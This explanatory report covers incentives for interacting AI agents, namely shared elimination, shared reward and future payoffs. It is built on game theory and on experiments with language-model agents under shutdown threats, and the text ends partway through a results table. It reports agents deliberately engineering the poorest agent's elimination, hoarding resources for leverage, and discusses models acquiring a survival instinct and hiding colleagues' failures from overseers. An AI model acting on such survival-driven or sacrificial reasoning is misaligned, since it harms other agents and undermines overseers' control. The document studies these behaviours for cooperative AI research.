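# Shared death, shared reward and future payoffs as incentives for interacting AI agents

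## What does it mean to tie an agent's incentives to its group or to its future?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, such as placing orders, writing and running code, or moving through a simulated world. When several agents act in one setting, each agent's payoff (what it gains or loses) usually depends on what the others do too. The system's designer can therefore change the agents' behaviour by changing their payoffs. The designer can make all the agents lose if the group fails, reward each agent for the group's result, or make an agent's later payoffs depend on how it acts now.

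In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) gives three agents 1, 5 and 6 units of a resource and three rounds to put 10 units into a common fund. Each agent keeps whatever it does not contribute. Together the agents have 2 units more than they need, but no agent has enough to fill the fund alone. If the fund is still short after the last round, the rules eliminate every remaining agent, which means they take no further part. Chen compares five versions that differ in what happens after an earlier failed round. In one, nothing happens until the end. The other four eliminate one agent after each failed round: a random one, the loser of a vote, the poorest, or the richest.

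A shared-death rule takes effect only at the end, eliminating every agent in the group if the group fails. Researchers have no settled term for this kind of rule, so this report uses the name for convenience.

Each rule changes what an agent can do to save itself. Suppose nobody contributes in the first round. Under the shared-death rule, all three agents survive, with 12 units between them and two rounds left. Under the rule against the poorest, the agent with 1 unit is eliminated, although the other two hold 11 and could have contributed the required 10 by themselves. That agent could not have saved itself, because contributing its single unit would have made it poorer. Under the rule against the richest, the agent with 6 units can save itself by contributing 2, which leaves it with 4 and puts the agent with 5 in danger. Chen ran language models, the text-predicting systems behind most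 current AI agents, through all five versions, but the incentives can be worked out from the arithmetic alone.

The arithmetic assumes that surviving is worth more to an agent than any number of units it could hoard. Chen's formal model builds this in by giving an agent one point for each unit it still holds, plus a survival bonus larger than all the units in the game combined. The model doesn't show whether real agents value anything this way, and much depends on whether they do.

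### Two small games

Game theory describes a situation like this by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sort the research on language-model agents under those three headings and a fourth, what each player knows. Two players and a single round are enough to show where the trouble comes from. Each agent chooses to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs are these:

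| What happens | Agent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Agent's payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| The agent cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |
| The agent defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two agents that each maximize only their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

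Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, the choices s\* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other choice sᵢ that it could make,

uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* stands for what everyone else does. An agent that leaves mutual defection on its own falls from 1 to 0, so it stays. An agent that leaves mutual cooperation on its own rises from 3 to 5, so it goes.

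The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who each choose between a stag and two hares. If they hunt the stag together, each gets 3, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after the hares alone gets 2, and if both go after them, each gets 1. Hunting the stag together is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 2. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. A hunter's best choice depends on how far he trusts the other. If the other hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag yields 3p on average and hunting hares yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so the stag is the better choice only when p is above one half.

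Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a cooperator could take 3 points away from a partner who defects on it. The payoff for defecting on a cooperator would fall from 5 to 2, and this one change would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make the general point that sanctions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which has several equilibria and requires the players to settle on the same one. Selfish agents can then sustain cooperation, but they may still fail to cooperate because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

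### Three levers

The first way to tie an agent's incentives to its group is shared loss. People in a leaking boat bail water even if they dislike one another, because they will all be in the water if it sinks. A shared-death rule is the extreme form of shared loss. It sharply lowers every agent's payoff when the group fails.

Shared reward, the second lever, works on the whole table. On many fishing boats each hand takes a share of the catch in place of a wage. In the prisoner's dilemma, pay each agent the average of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation still pays 3 and mutual defection 1, but when one cooperates and the other defects, both now get 2.5. Cooperating is better if the other cooperates (3 against 2.5) and better if the other defects (2.5 against 1), so the dilemma is gone. Designers can also go part of the way. Hao and colleagues write the mixture as

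u = α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (team payoff),

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent is out for itself, and at α = 0 only the team's result counts.

The fishing boat also shows how shared reward can fail. Suppose six crew members split the catch equally, and an extra hour of hauling by one of them brings in fish worth 60. He gets only 10 of that, so if an hour's rest is worth 20 to him, he rests, and the crew as a whole is 40 worse off. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. It did not arise in the averaged prisoner's dilemma because averaging shared the losses as well as the gains, whereas the crew share the fish but not the tiredness of the man who hauls.

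The third lever works through the agent's own future payoffs rather than the group's. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable buyer. The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later counts now. At 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes a round after that. At 0.1, the next round's 3 is worth only 0.3, and the supplier has little reason not to cheat. Even the prisoner's dilemma can have a different outcome when the same two agents play it repeatedly.

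These incentives overlap because elimination harms an agent mostly by taking away its future payoffs. An agent with fifty rounds left at 3 points each has 150 points to lose, before discounting. In its last round it has almost nothing to lose, so the threat of a shared death should have little effect on it.

### What "death" can mean for software

A person dies once. A program can stop in several ways, and some of them are hardly losses at all.

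In training, an agent's "death" usually means that its episode ends. An episode is one run through a task from start to finish, so an agent that dies halfway collects nothing more from that run. The model behind it then starts the next episode. Losing a budget is milder, because the agent keeps running but can no longer pay for computing time or the tools it needs. Chen uses elimination as a stand-in for operational consequences such as shutdown and throttling (slowing an agent down or rationing its resources). Chen notes that a real deployment might instead make the group retry, hand the task to another agent or cut a budget.

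Stopping an instance is closer to the ordinary meaning of "death". One running process ends, though the same model may be running in thousands of others. An agent's context can also be discarded. The context is the text given to the language model, which includes its instructions, the conversation and the record of its work so far. Language models are stateless, as *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out, so builders add memory to simulate continuity between calls. Wiping that memory removes whatever made the agent different from a fresh copy, even if the software keeps running.

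Which of these ends the agent depends on what one takes the agent to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, set out five candidates for what a model's "I" could refer to, each with its own condition for ending. If the agent is its weights, the numbers that training produced, it ends when no copy of them exists anywhere. If it is the running process, it ends when that process does, even if someone saves the context and replays it. If it is a whole family of models, it ends when the family has no members left. If it is a goal or a set of preferences, it lasts as long as some system pursues that goal or has those preferences. Deleting a saved copy of the weights could thus be destruction, a small reduction or no loss at all. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead treats the agent as its lasting identity, memory and code, so its owner can swap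 the underlying model without ending it.

Copies make it harder for a designer to rely on a shared-death rule. If one model fills all three seats in Chen's game, a shared death stops three processes but leaves the weights unchanged, so an agent that identified with its weights would lose nothing. But an agent's goals may instead refer to itself in particular. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that its copies would then count as separate agents whose success or failure does not matter to it. In that case, the rule would threaten each of the three with a real loss.

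### Incentives in training and incentives in a prompt

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* explains that in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, the model never receives anything. The model acts over many episodes, and a separate function scores what it did. That score is the reward. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The post compares this to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. He ends up with dogs that sit without ever having used a biscuit as an incentive.

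Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes that a trained agent need not come to value its reward. Reward shapes the network, but this leaves open what the resulting agent pursues, if anything.

An incentive that acts through training can work even if the agent doesn't care about the outcome. A shared-death rule works in training if the group's failure lowers every member's episode score, because training then makes the behaviour that led to the failure less likely. Calling an event "death" does not by itself discourage it. If an agent earns a point for every step it survives, it loses ten points by dying with ten steps left. If the designer instead subtracts a point per step to encourage speed, the same death avoids a ten-point loss, and training will favour agents that die early unless the reward for success or a separate penalty for death outweighs that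 benefit.

Unlike an incentive used in training, an incentive in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt only states, for example, that the group will be shut down if it fails or that the best agent will get a bonus. Anagnou and Salge argue that reward or punishment can change behaviour only if there is something the agent cares about, or at least acts as if it cares about. They hold that language models have no stake in their own continuation, because these models have no needs and no body to keep alive. If they are right, threatening a model with shutdown might not change what it does.

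An instance learns nothing from being shut down. Carrying out the threat can therefore influence later behaviour only if the shutdown feeds into further training, or if another agent remembers it and treats it as a bad outcome.

Prompted incentives might still work. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes that a prompt gives the model, as when a game's instructions tell it to maximise its points, from stakes that the model acquired in training and carries from one conversation to the next. The second kind could include something like survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) argues that human writing is full of reasoning about staying alive, and that a model may adopt this pattern by learning to predict such writing. The pattern would count as a stake under Anagnou and Salge's definition if the agent's behaviour changed when its survival was threatened, whatever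 is or isn't going on inside it. They also warn that agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve while behaving just as before, which would mean that the sanction did not threaten anything they have a stake in.

It also matters how the prompt builds the incentive in. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) separate binding incentives, such as a penalty that the rules of a bargaining game subtract from a player's score, from verbal ones, such as "you are graded on accuracy". A binding incentive changes which move wins, but the model still has to treat winning as worth something. A designer can't solve this just by asking the model what it would like and offering that. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) point out in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that a model's consistent choice of one outcome over another shows how it ranks them,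 but does not establish that the preferred outcome will motivate it to do anything.

### Why cooperative AI research studies such levers

Much AI safety work tries to give a single model good aims, but that may not be enough when there are several agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that agents can each be faithful to the people they serve and still come into conflict, because those people want different things. Even agents with a common goal can fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* similarly argues that free-riding and overuse can recur among agents that share tools and limited resources, and asks researchers to evaluate the rules and sanctions around the models as well as the models themselves.

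The field of cooperative AI works on this problem. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, states the aim as redesigning the interaction without changing the agents' goals. The designer of a marketplace may have no control over what the agents in it want, and cannot count on all of them having instructions to be kind. So the field looks for arrangements under which even an agent that cares only about itself does well by cooperating. These include repeated interactions and contracts, such as an agreement between roommates that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning.

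A theorem states that if every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, then each of the four mechanisms Tewolde compares (repetition, reputation, contracts, and handing the decision to a mediator) can support that outcome in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer the 3 they each get from cooperating to the 1 they each get from defecting. The equilibrium that supports the better outcome is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because it also excludes threats nobody would carry out. The theorem does not guarantee that actual agents will find this equilibrium.

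Shared loss and future payoffs fit this programme well enough, since a designer can impose both from outside. Shared reward fits less well because, when it acts through training, it changes the agent itself, which may then serve its group even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. The group's interests may also differ from those of people outside it. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, they are cooperating by every definition above, but the sellers' customers pay more.

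## Why would the threat of a shared death make selfish agents cooperate?

The standard model of a shared loss is the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players may all lose what they have kept if their combined contributions miss a target. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to study why groups fail to prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, then sees what the others put in. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, each player keeps its remaining units. Otherwise, with probability p, all the players lose theirs.

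Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which puts the game to language models, write the payoff of a player i that contributes xᵢ in total as

uᵢ = 40 − xᵢ, if the pool reaches 120;

uᵢ = 0 with probability p, and 40 − xᵢ otherwise, if it does not.

A shared-death rule corresponds to p = 1 if savings are worth nothing to a dead agent. Lower values of p describe a disaster that might not happen, or a threat that its maker might not carry out.

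### When paying is worth it

If the six players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. Suppose five players pay this share and the sixth is deciding whether to join them. If it pays nothing, the pool stops at 100, short of the target, and the sixth player keeps its 40 units with probability 1 − p, so it expects 40 × (1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 4 units, much worse than the 20 it would keep by paying. At p = 0.3 it is 28, so the player does better by paying nothing.

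The two choices are worth the same when 40 × (1 − p) = 20, which gives p = 1/2. Huynh and colleagues call this value the pivot and show that it equals the target divided by everything the players own, 120/240. A lower target therefore needs a weaker threat, so if the pool had to hold only 60 units, a one-in-four risk would be enough.

In Chen's game, where three agents with 1, 5 and 6 units must raise 10, the pivot would be 10/12, or 0.83, if the agents cared only about units. Adding a survival bonus of 13 points, just over the 12 units in the game, lowers it to about 0.24. So a threat too small to make agents cooperate when they care only about units can still do so if they also value survival itself.

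The players need not contribute equally. Huynh and colleagues prove that, for p below 1, the target-reaching equilibria are exactly those in which the pool holds 120 and nobody has contributed more than 40 × p. At p = 0.9, four players could contribute 30 each while two contribute nothing. The four keep contributing because each is left with 10, whereas a player that withdrew would expect only 4. The other two keep all 40. The threat can therefore get the group to its target without eliminating free-riding, and within any group, a player that contributes less always expects more than one that contributes more.

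### Why the threat may still fail

Now suppose nobody else contributes. One player can contribute at most 40 units, which is too little to save the group, and it might have kept any unit it contributes. "Nobody contributes" is therefore a Nash equilibrium whatever the risk. At p = 1, contributing doesn't change the player's payoff, because it loses its savings either way.

This is the stag hunt again, with five partners in place of one. Let q be the chance that the other five pay their 100 units, and suppose that otherwise they fall too far short for one player to close the gap. Paying 20 is then worth 20 with probability q and 20 × (1 − p) the rest of the time. Paying nothing is worth 40 × (1 − p) in both cases. Paying comes out ahead when

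q > (1 − p)/p.

| Risk of loss, p | Expected payoff from paying 20 if the others pay | Expected payoff from paying nothing | How likely the others must be to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 28 | No likelihood is high enough |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Certain, just to break even |
| 0.6 | 20 | 16 | Above 67% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | Above 11% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Anything above zero |

A severe threat makes failure worse and also reduces how much trust an agent needs before it contributes. If the other five decide independently, each has to be about 92% likely to contribute at p = 0.6, but only about 64% likely at p = 0.9. In a group of 100 with the same fair share, each of the others would have to be about 98% likely to contribute even at p = 0.9, because all 99 must do so.

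Playing over ten rounds lets players see whom they can trust, but also gives them a reason to wait. A group can contribute nothing for five rounds and still succeed if everyone contributes 4 in each of the remaining five. Each player would like to see whether the others will contribute more than their share before contributing. Huynh and colleagues cite evolutionary simulations in which players that held back early and made up the difference later did better than players that contributed a steady fair share.

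### What people did

Milinski and colleagues tested the game on thirty groups of six students, who started with €40 each and could lose real money. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Risk of losing all savings | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Expected payoffs predict the direction of these results. At 10% risk, a player expects 36 by paying nothing and has no selfish reason to aim for the target. At 50%, paying breaks even at best. At 90%, every player stood to gain from success, yet half the groups failed. They missed only narrowly, so most of their members had evidently been paying. Ten groups per condition is a small sample, but the result suggests that a strong threat is not enough by itself.

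In an experiment described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game was going. With these messages, players inclined to cooperate kept contributing for longer when the group had fallen behind, while committed free riders didn't change their behavior. This fits the trust condition above, because a message can raise a player's estimate of q but can't give a player a reason to contribute if that player expects the others to contribute the full amount.

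### Risk and group size

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, model players who revise their behaviour by copying whoever is doing better. A cooperator contributes a fixed fraction c of its endowment and a defector contributes nothing. If a group of N players has fewer than M cooperators, then with probability r all its members lose what they have left.

A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. With fewer, the group fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. Cooperating therefore pays, on average, when

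(chance of being the decisive contributor) × r > c.

In groups of six that need three cooperators, where contributing costs a tenth of the endowment, a player's contribution is decisive with probability 10x²(1 − x)³ if a fraction x of the population cooperates. This probability peaks at about 0.35, so contributing is never worthwhile unless r is above roughly 0.29. At r = 1, it is worthwhile when between 12% and about 73% of the population cooperates. Below 12%, cooperation dies out because one more contribution would save too few groups. Above 12%, cooperation spreads until it reaches about 73%, where so many groups are already safe that another contribution is usually wasted. At r = 0.5, the lower threshold rises to about 20% and the level where cooperation settles falls to 63%.

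Large groups do worse because each player is less likely to be decisive. When half the population cooperates, a player in a group of six that needs three cooperators is decisive 31% of the time. In a group of 48 that needs 24, the figure is 11%, barely enough to justify the same contribution even when the loss is certain. Santos and Pacheco conclude that several small agreements may work better than one that includes everybody. They also find that in small populations, chance and copying errors can move the players past the barrier to cooperation, so when the risk is high, most players cooperate most of the time, however many cooperated at the start. This doesn't help a designer who starts one group of agents once, because those agents don't imitate one another.

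*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies nearly the same model to AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines. In its version, failure destroys only a fraction m of what each player has, so r × m replaces r. A certain loss of half one's holdings then has the same effect as an even chance of losing everything, at least for players who care only about their average payoff. A designer may therefore be able to get the effect of a shared death from a budget cut that is less severe but more likely.

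Adding reliable cooperators can make other players contribute less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) studies groups that mix adaptive players with AI agents whose behaviour is fixed. If a group needs three contributors and already contains three agents that always contribute, the adaptive players have no reason to contribute. They contribute more when the fixed agents are uncooperative and the risk is high. But when the group needs five of its six members to contribute, reliable agents encourage the others by making a difficult target easier to reach.

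### Forfeiting the catch

Economists arrived at a similar threat by asking how to pay a team when nobody can see who worked. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, shows why sharing the output isn't enough.

If all six men in the earlier fishing crew work the extra hour, the additional catch is worth 360. Each man's share is 60, which leaves him 40 better off after subtracting 20 for his effort. If one man rests, the additional catch is worth only 300, but he still gets a share of 50 and avoids the effort.

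No way of dividing the whole catch among the crew will deter everyone from resting. Each man's pay would have to drop by at least 20 when the catch drops from 360 to 300. Because the skipper can't tell who rested, the pay of all six would have to drop, by at least 120 altogether, but the catch is only 60 smaller. At least 60 worth of fish would therefore have to go to someone outside the crew or be thrown overboard. Border (2004) gives the general proof in *Moral hazard in teams* that if a team divides exactly what it produces, no sharing rule based on total output makes the most efficient effort an equilibrium.

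The solution is to let the team's total pay differ from the value of what it produces. Border's version pays each member a fixed amount if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. The payment only has to exceed the cost of the effort. If each fisherman gets 30 when the extra catch reaches 360, one who hauls ends up 10 ahead, while one who rests gets nothing, because each member's effort now decides whether the team reaches the target. A shared death works the same way, except that the agent stands to lose its life instead of its pay.

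Like the collective-risk dilemma, this contract also has a bad equilibrium. If a fisherman expects someone else to rest, his hour of work would be wasted, so he may as well rest too. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that for this reason such contracts don't guarantee the efficient result.

Rasmusen also notes that after a failure, with 300 units of fish on the deck, all six men would rather tear up the contract and share the fish than throw them away. To make the threat credible, they need an outsider who is entitled to the forfeited catch and will insist on having it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) calls this outsider a "budget breaker" and notes that the argument gives a reason for outsiders to own firms.

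But the outsider now earns more if the crew fails. With wages of 30, he keeps 180 if the crew succeeds and 300 if one man rests. He could pay a fisherman 50 to rest, and both would be better off. Lower wages can't remove the temptation, because the outsider would prefer success only if he kept at least 300 of the 360, leaving each fisherman at most 10 for work that costs him 20. In *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue that this kind of temptation explains why firms more often pay for supervision than rely on forfeiture.

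Rasmusen's own proposal keeps the fish within the crew and relies on the members' dislike of risk. After a shortfall, a "scapegoat" contract punishes one member chosen at random and divides the proceeds among the rest. A "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives all the proceeds. If the worst punishment is to receive nothing, a man who rested has a five-in-six chance of 60 under the scapegoat contract and a one-in-six chance of 300 under the massacre contract. Both are worth 50 on average, but the massacre is riskier. Rasmusen proves that if any contract that pays out the whole output can work, the massacre contract does. The proof depends on the members being risk-averse. An agent that maximises its average score, which is what reinforcement learning usually aims to produce, would value both gambles at 50 and would therefore rest under either contract.

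### Would the designer carry it out?

A developer who shuts down a failed group of AI agents usually gains nothing and loses the agents' half-finished work, the context they have built up and perhaps a service that customers are using. The developer is therefore tempted to spare the group, and agents that expect to be spared have less reason to avoid failure.

A stated punishment, however severe, works only as far as the agents believe in it. In the collective-risk dilemma, suppose the stated rule is certain elimination, but the designer carries it out only four times in ten. If the agents know that, they are playing at p = 0.4. This is below the threshold of one half, so a group of selfish agents in that game has no equilibrium in which it reaches the target.

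Rasmusen suggests imposing the penalty automatically, as soon as the low output appears and before anyone can renegotiate. This is easier with software than with a fishing crew, because a script can end every process in the group when a test fails. But the script will also do so when the test was wrong, or when the group narrowly missed the target and was about to recover. A designer who keeps the power to correct such mistakes can also use it to waive a penalty the group deserved.

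If restarting the agents is easy, the designer loses little by carrying out the threat, so the threat is easier to believe. But it may also matter less to an agent that doesn't distinguish itself from the copy that would replace it.

The threat also reaches only what the designer can observe, and it gives every member a reason to help hide a colleague's failure.

### When failure already looks certain

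A shared penalty motivates an agent only while the group can still avoid it. Suppose that after eight rounds of the collective-risk dilemma the pool holds 70 units. Even if all six players contribute the maximum in both remaining rounds, they will add only 48, and the total of 118 will fall short of the target. Any further contribution therefore only reduces the player's own savings. At any risk below 1, selfish players who have been contributing steadily should stop at once.

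Lenders have met this problem in joint-liability loans, where all the members of a borrowing group lose access to credit if the group doesn't repay in full. If five borrowers each owe 100 and value future loans at 150, any of them with the money would repay an individual loan. Under joint liability, if one can't pay, the other four will still cover the full debt, because the 125 they each owe is less than the value of future loans. If two can't pay, the remaining three would owe 167 each, which is more than future loans are worth to them, so they default even though each would have repaid an individual loan. In a 1995 analysis, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that joint liability can lead groups to repay some loans that would otherwise default, but can also cause defaults on loans that would have been repaid individually.

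Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested joint liability with a bank in the Philippines. In one trial, they removed it from randomly chosen existing groups, and default did not rise over the next three years. In another, they randomly assigned new areas to group or individual liability and again found no difference in default. Groups kept meeting weekly in both trials, so some social pressure may have survived without the shared penalty. Borrowers with individual loans still had their own future credit to protect. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that a shared penalty may add little when each member already has a good reason to perform.

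### Uncertain targets and single mistakes

The threat works best when every player knows the exact target. Suppose instead that the six players know only that the target lies between 100 and 140, with every value equally likely, and let p be 0.9. Paying 140 together would make them safe and leave each with 16.7. But a player that cuts its payment by 2 keeps 18.7 and faces only a 4.5% chance of losing it, so it expects 17.8. The others have the same reason to cut. If players can pay any amount and all pay the same, they stop cutting at about 19.4 each, or 116 in total. They then keep their savings less than half the time and expect only 9.6 each.

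Holmstrom's forfeiture rule has the same weakness if the catch depends on the weather as well as on the work, because one man's effort then only changes the odds that the crew gets paid.

Agents also make mistakes. Suppose a group acts once, any single error kills everyone, and each agent independently errs 1% of the time. The chance that all n agents survive is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.91 for nine agents and 0.37 for a hundred. If the agents are already doing their best, no incentive can improve these odds.

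Errors also weaken the incentive to try. In the group of a hundred, the other 99 agents all succeed only 37% of the time, so an agent's own care makes no difference the other 63% of the time. In a group of a thousand, the others all succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. A selfish agent in that group would make almost no effort to avoid errors, even though the penalty is death.

Tolerating a few errors makes the group more likely to survive but weakens each agent's selfish reason to take care. If the group of a hundred is allowed up to three failures, its chance of surviving rises from 37% to 98%. But an agent's own performance then decides the outcome only when exactly three of the others fail, which happens about 6% of the time. An agent that would certainly fail without taking care therefore has a selfish reason to take it only if the burden of the effort is less than about 6% of what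 it stands to lose. If no failures were allowed, the limit would be about 37%.

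## Do language-model agents respond to a shared death?

If an agent cooperates because of the threat of a shared loss, it should cooperate less when the threat weakens and stop when the threat disappears. Researchers can test this more easily with language models than with people, because they can put the same agents through thousands of games and change one sentence of the rules. Chen (2026) changes who dies after a failed round, and Huynh and colleagues (2026) change how likely the group is to lose everything.

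### Five rules for who dies

Chen uses 228 games, including the one with 1, 5 and 6 units and a target of 10. They combine each of the 19 ways to split 12 whole units among three agents with each target from 1 to 12. Seven models played every game four to six times under each of the five rules, for a total of 33,924 plays. In each play, all three agents were copies of the same model. The prompts told the agents to survive and become the richest, and differed only in the clause that stated the rule.

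That clause matters a great deal if nobody contributes in the first round of the 1-5-6 game. The group can still reach the target of 10 units if the rule kills nobody before the end, or kills only the poorest agent. If it kills the richest, that agent's 6 units are lost. The other two hold only 6 between them, so they can't reach the target, and all three agents will be dead by the end. If the victim is drawn at random, the group can recover only if the draw picks the agent with 1 unit, which happens one time in three. If the agents vote, the group can recover only if they choose that same agent.

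The table shows the average percentage of agents that died under each rule. The last column gives the percentage of games under the poorest-dies rule in which a poorest agent died.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Poorest agent died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 59 |
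| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 63 |

The all-or-nothing rule in the first column was the safest for six of the seven models, and for five of those six the death rate rounds to zero. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, whose groups failed mostly when the target was a moderate share of their resources and did better when it was everything they had. This may be because agents can't rely on others to make up a shortfall when the target is 12 out of 12 units, since holding back a single unit kills the whole group. Gemini 3 Pro's death rate also fell, to 9%, when the richest agent stood to die after a failed round, as that agent usually contributed enough to prevent the failure.

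The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how the other rules failed. Under the random rule, about half of GPT-5.1's first-round reasoning in failed games included the point that contributing would not lower the agent's own risk. When a vote was to follow, GPT-5.1's groups raised only 5% of the target in the first round, because the agents kept their units to bargain with. Under the richest-dies rule, GPT-4.1 mini often tried to avoid being the richest and left the fund just short. Victims then took an average of 3.7 units with them, and the survivors could still cover the shortfall in only a third of games, compared with 96% when the poorest died.

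Some agents sacrificed the poorest agent on purpose. One wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant." It planned to outlive the others and then contribute the whole target of 12 units alone, but no agent in that game had more than 10, so carrying out the full plan would have killed it too.

### A shared death in every version

Under all five rules, every surviving agent dies if the fund is still short after the last round. Chen's comparison therefore shows the effect of adding single eliminations to a shared death. These eliminations did harm for most models. The comparison can't show whether the shared death itself helped, because no group played without it. Testing that would require a sixth version, in which a group that falls short fails but everyone lives.

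Some of the all-or-nothing rule's advantage also comes from giving agents more time to reach the target. Three agents that spread their payments evenly over three rounds reach it without a death under this rule. Under any of the other rules, one agent dies after the first round and another after the second on the same schedule.

Chen also compares each model with a simulated group that plays the best cooperative equilibrium but makes a random move 10% of the time. The raw death rates are a better guide than this benchmark, because the simulated group's own death rate is 47% under the all-or-nothing rule and 4% under the poorest-dies rule. Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under the all-or-nothing rule, yet it comes out slightly safer than the benchmark.

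The agents could not talk to one another, so they could not make promises or plot together. Human groups in a similar game did better when they could exchange messages. Language models might too, but they might also use messages to agree on a victim. The findings are also limited by the models Chen used. Chen ran them between January and July 2026, several were the small, cheap versions of their families, and none is among the strongest available at the end of the year.

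### Naming the victim

Chen then tested whether naming the victim in the prompt matters. GPT-5.1 played 17 of the games under the poorest-dies rule, each for a single round so that the agents could not learn from earlier deaths. A poorest agent died in 81% of games when the prompt named the poorest as the victim, but in 22% when Chen removed that sentence and changed nothing else. Without the sentence, average contributions rose from 29% of the target to 129%.

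Over three rounds, most of this protection disappeared. A poorest agent died in 65% of games when the prompt didn't name the victim, compared with 87% when it did. After the first death, agents could see whom the rule had killed, and about two thirds of their later reasoning included a guess at the hidden target. Under the richest-dies rule, leaving the victim unnamed raised deaths by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew that it needed to save itself.

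Chen concludes that naming the victim, rather than the payoffs, drives the targeting. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because removing the sentence left the payoffs unchanged but meant the agents no longer knew what they were. An agent that knows the poorest will die can work out that it is safe while someone else is poorer, whereas an agent without that information has to worry about itself. A purely selfish agent that calculated its payoffs would therefore also behave differently in the two cases, and would go back to targeting the poorest once it had worked out the rule, much as GPT-5.1 did.

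In a cleaner test of wording, Chen removed the dramatic phrases from the three-round prompt but kept the information, and a poorest agent still died in 84% of games. When the prompt told agents to cooperate instead of to become the richest, the figure fell to 68%. So GPT-5.1 did respond to the rule, and the goal in its prompt made a moderate difference.

### Risk from zero to certainty

Huynh and colleagues include a condition missing from Chen's benchmark, in which a group can fail without losing anything. Their collective-risk dilemma has six players with 40 units each, ten rounds and a target of 120. Five models of the kind a company might run in large numbers played 3,950 games, ten for each combination of conditions. In self-play, the simplest set-up, copies of one model filled all six seats. The researchers varied the stated risk from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

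The first four columns of figures show how many units the average player paid out of its 40. The last two show how many groups reached the target.

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | Reached target, no risk | Reached target, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
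| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
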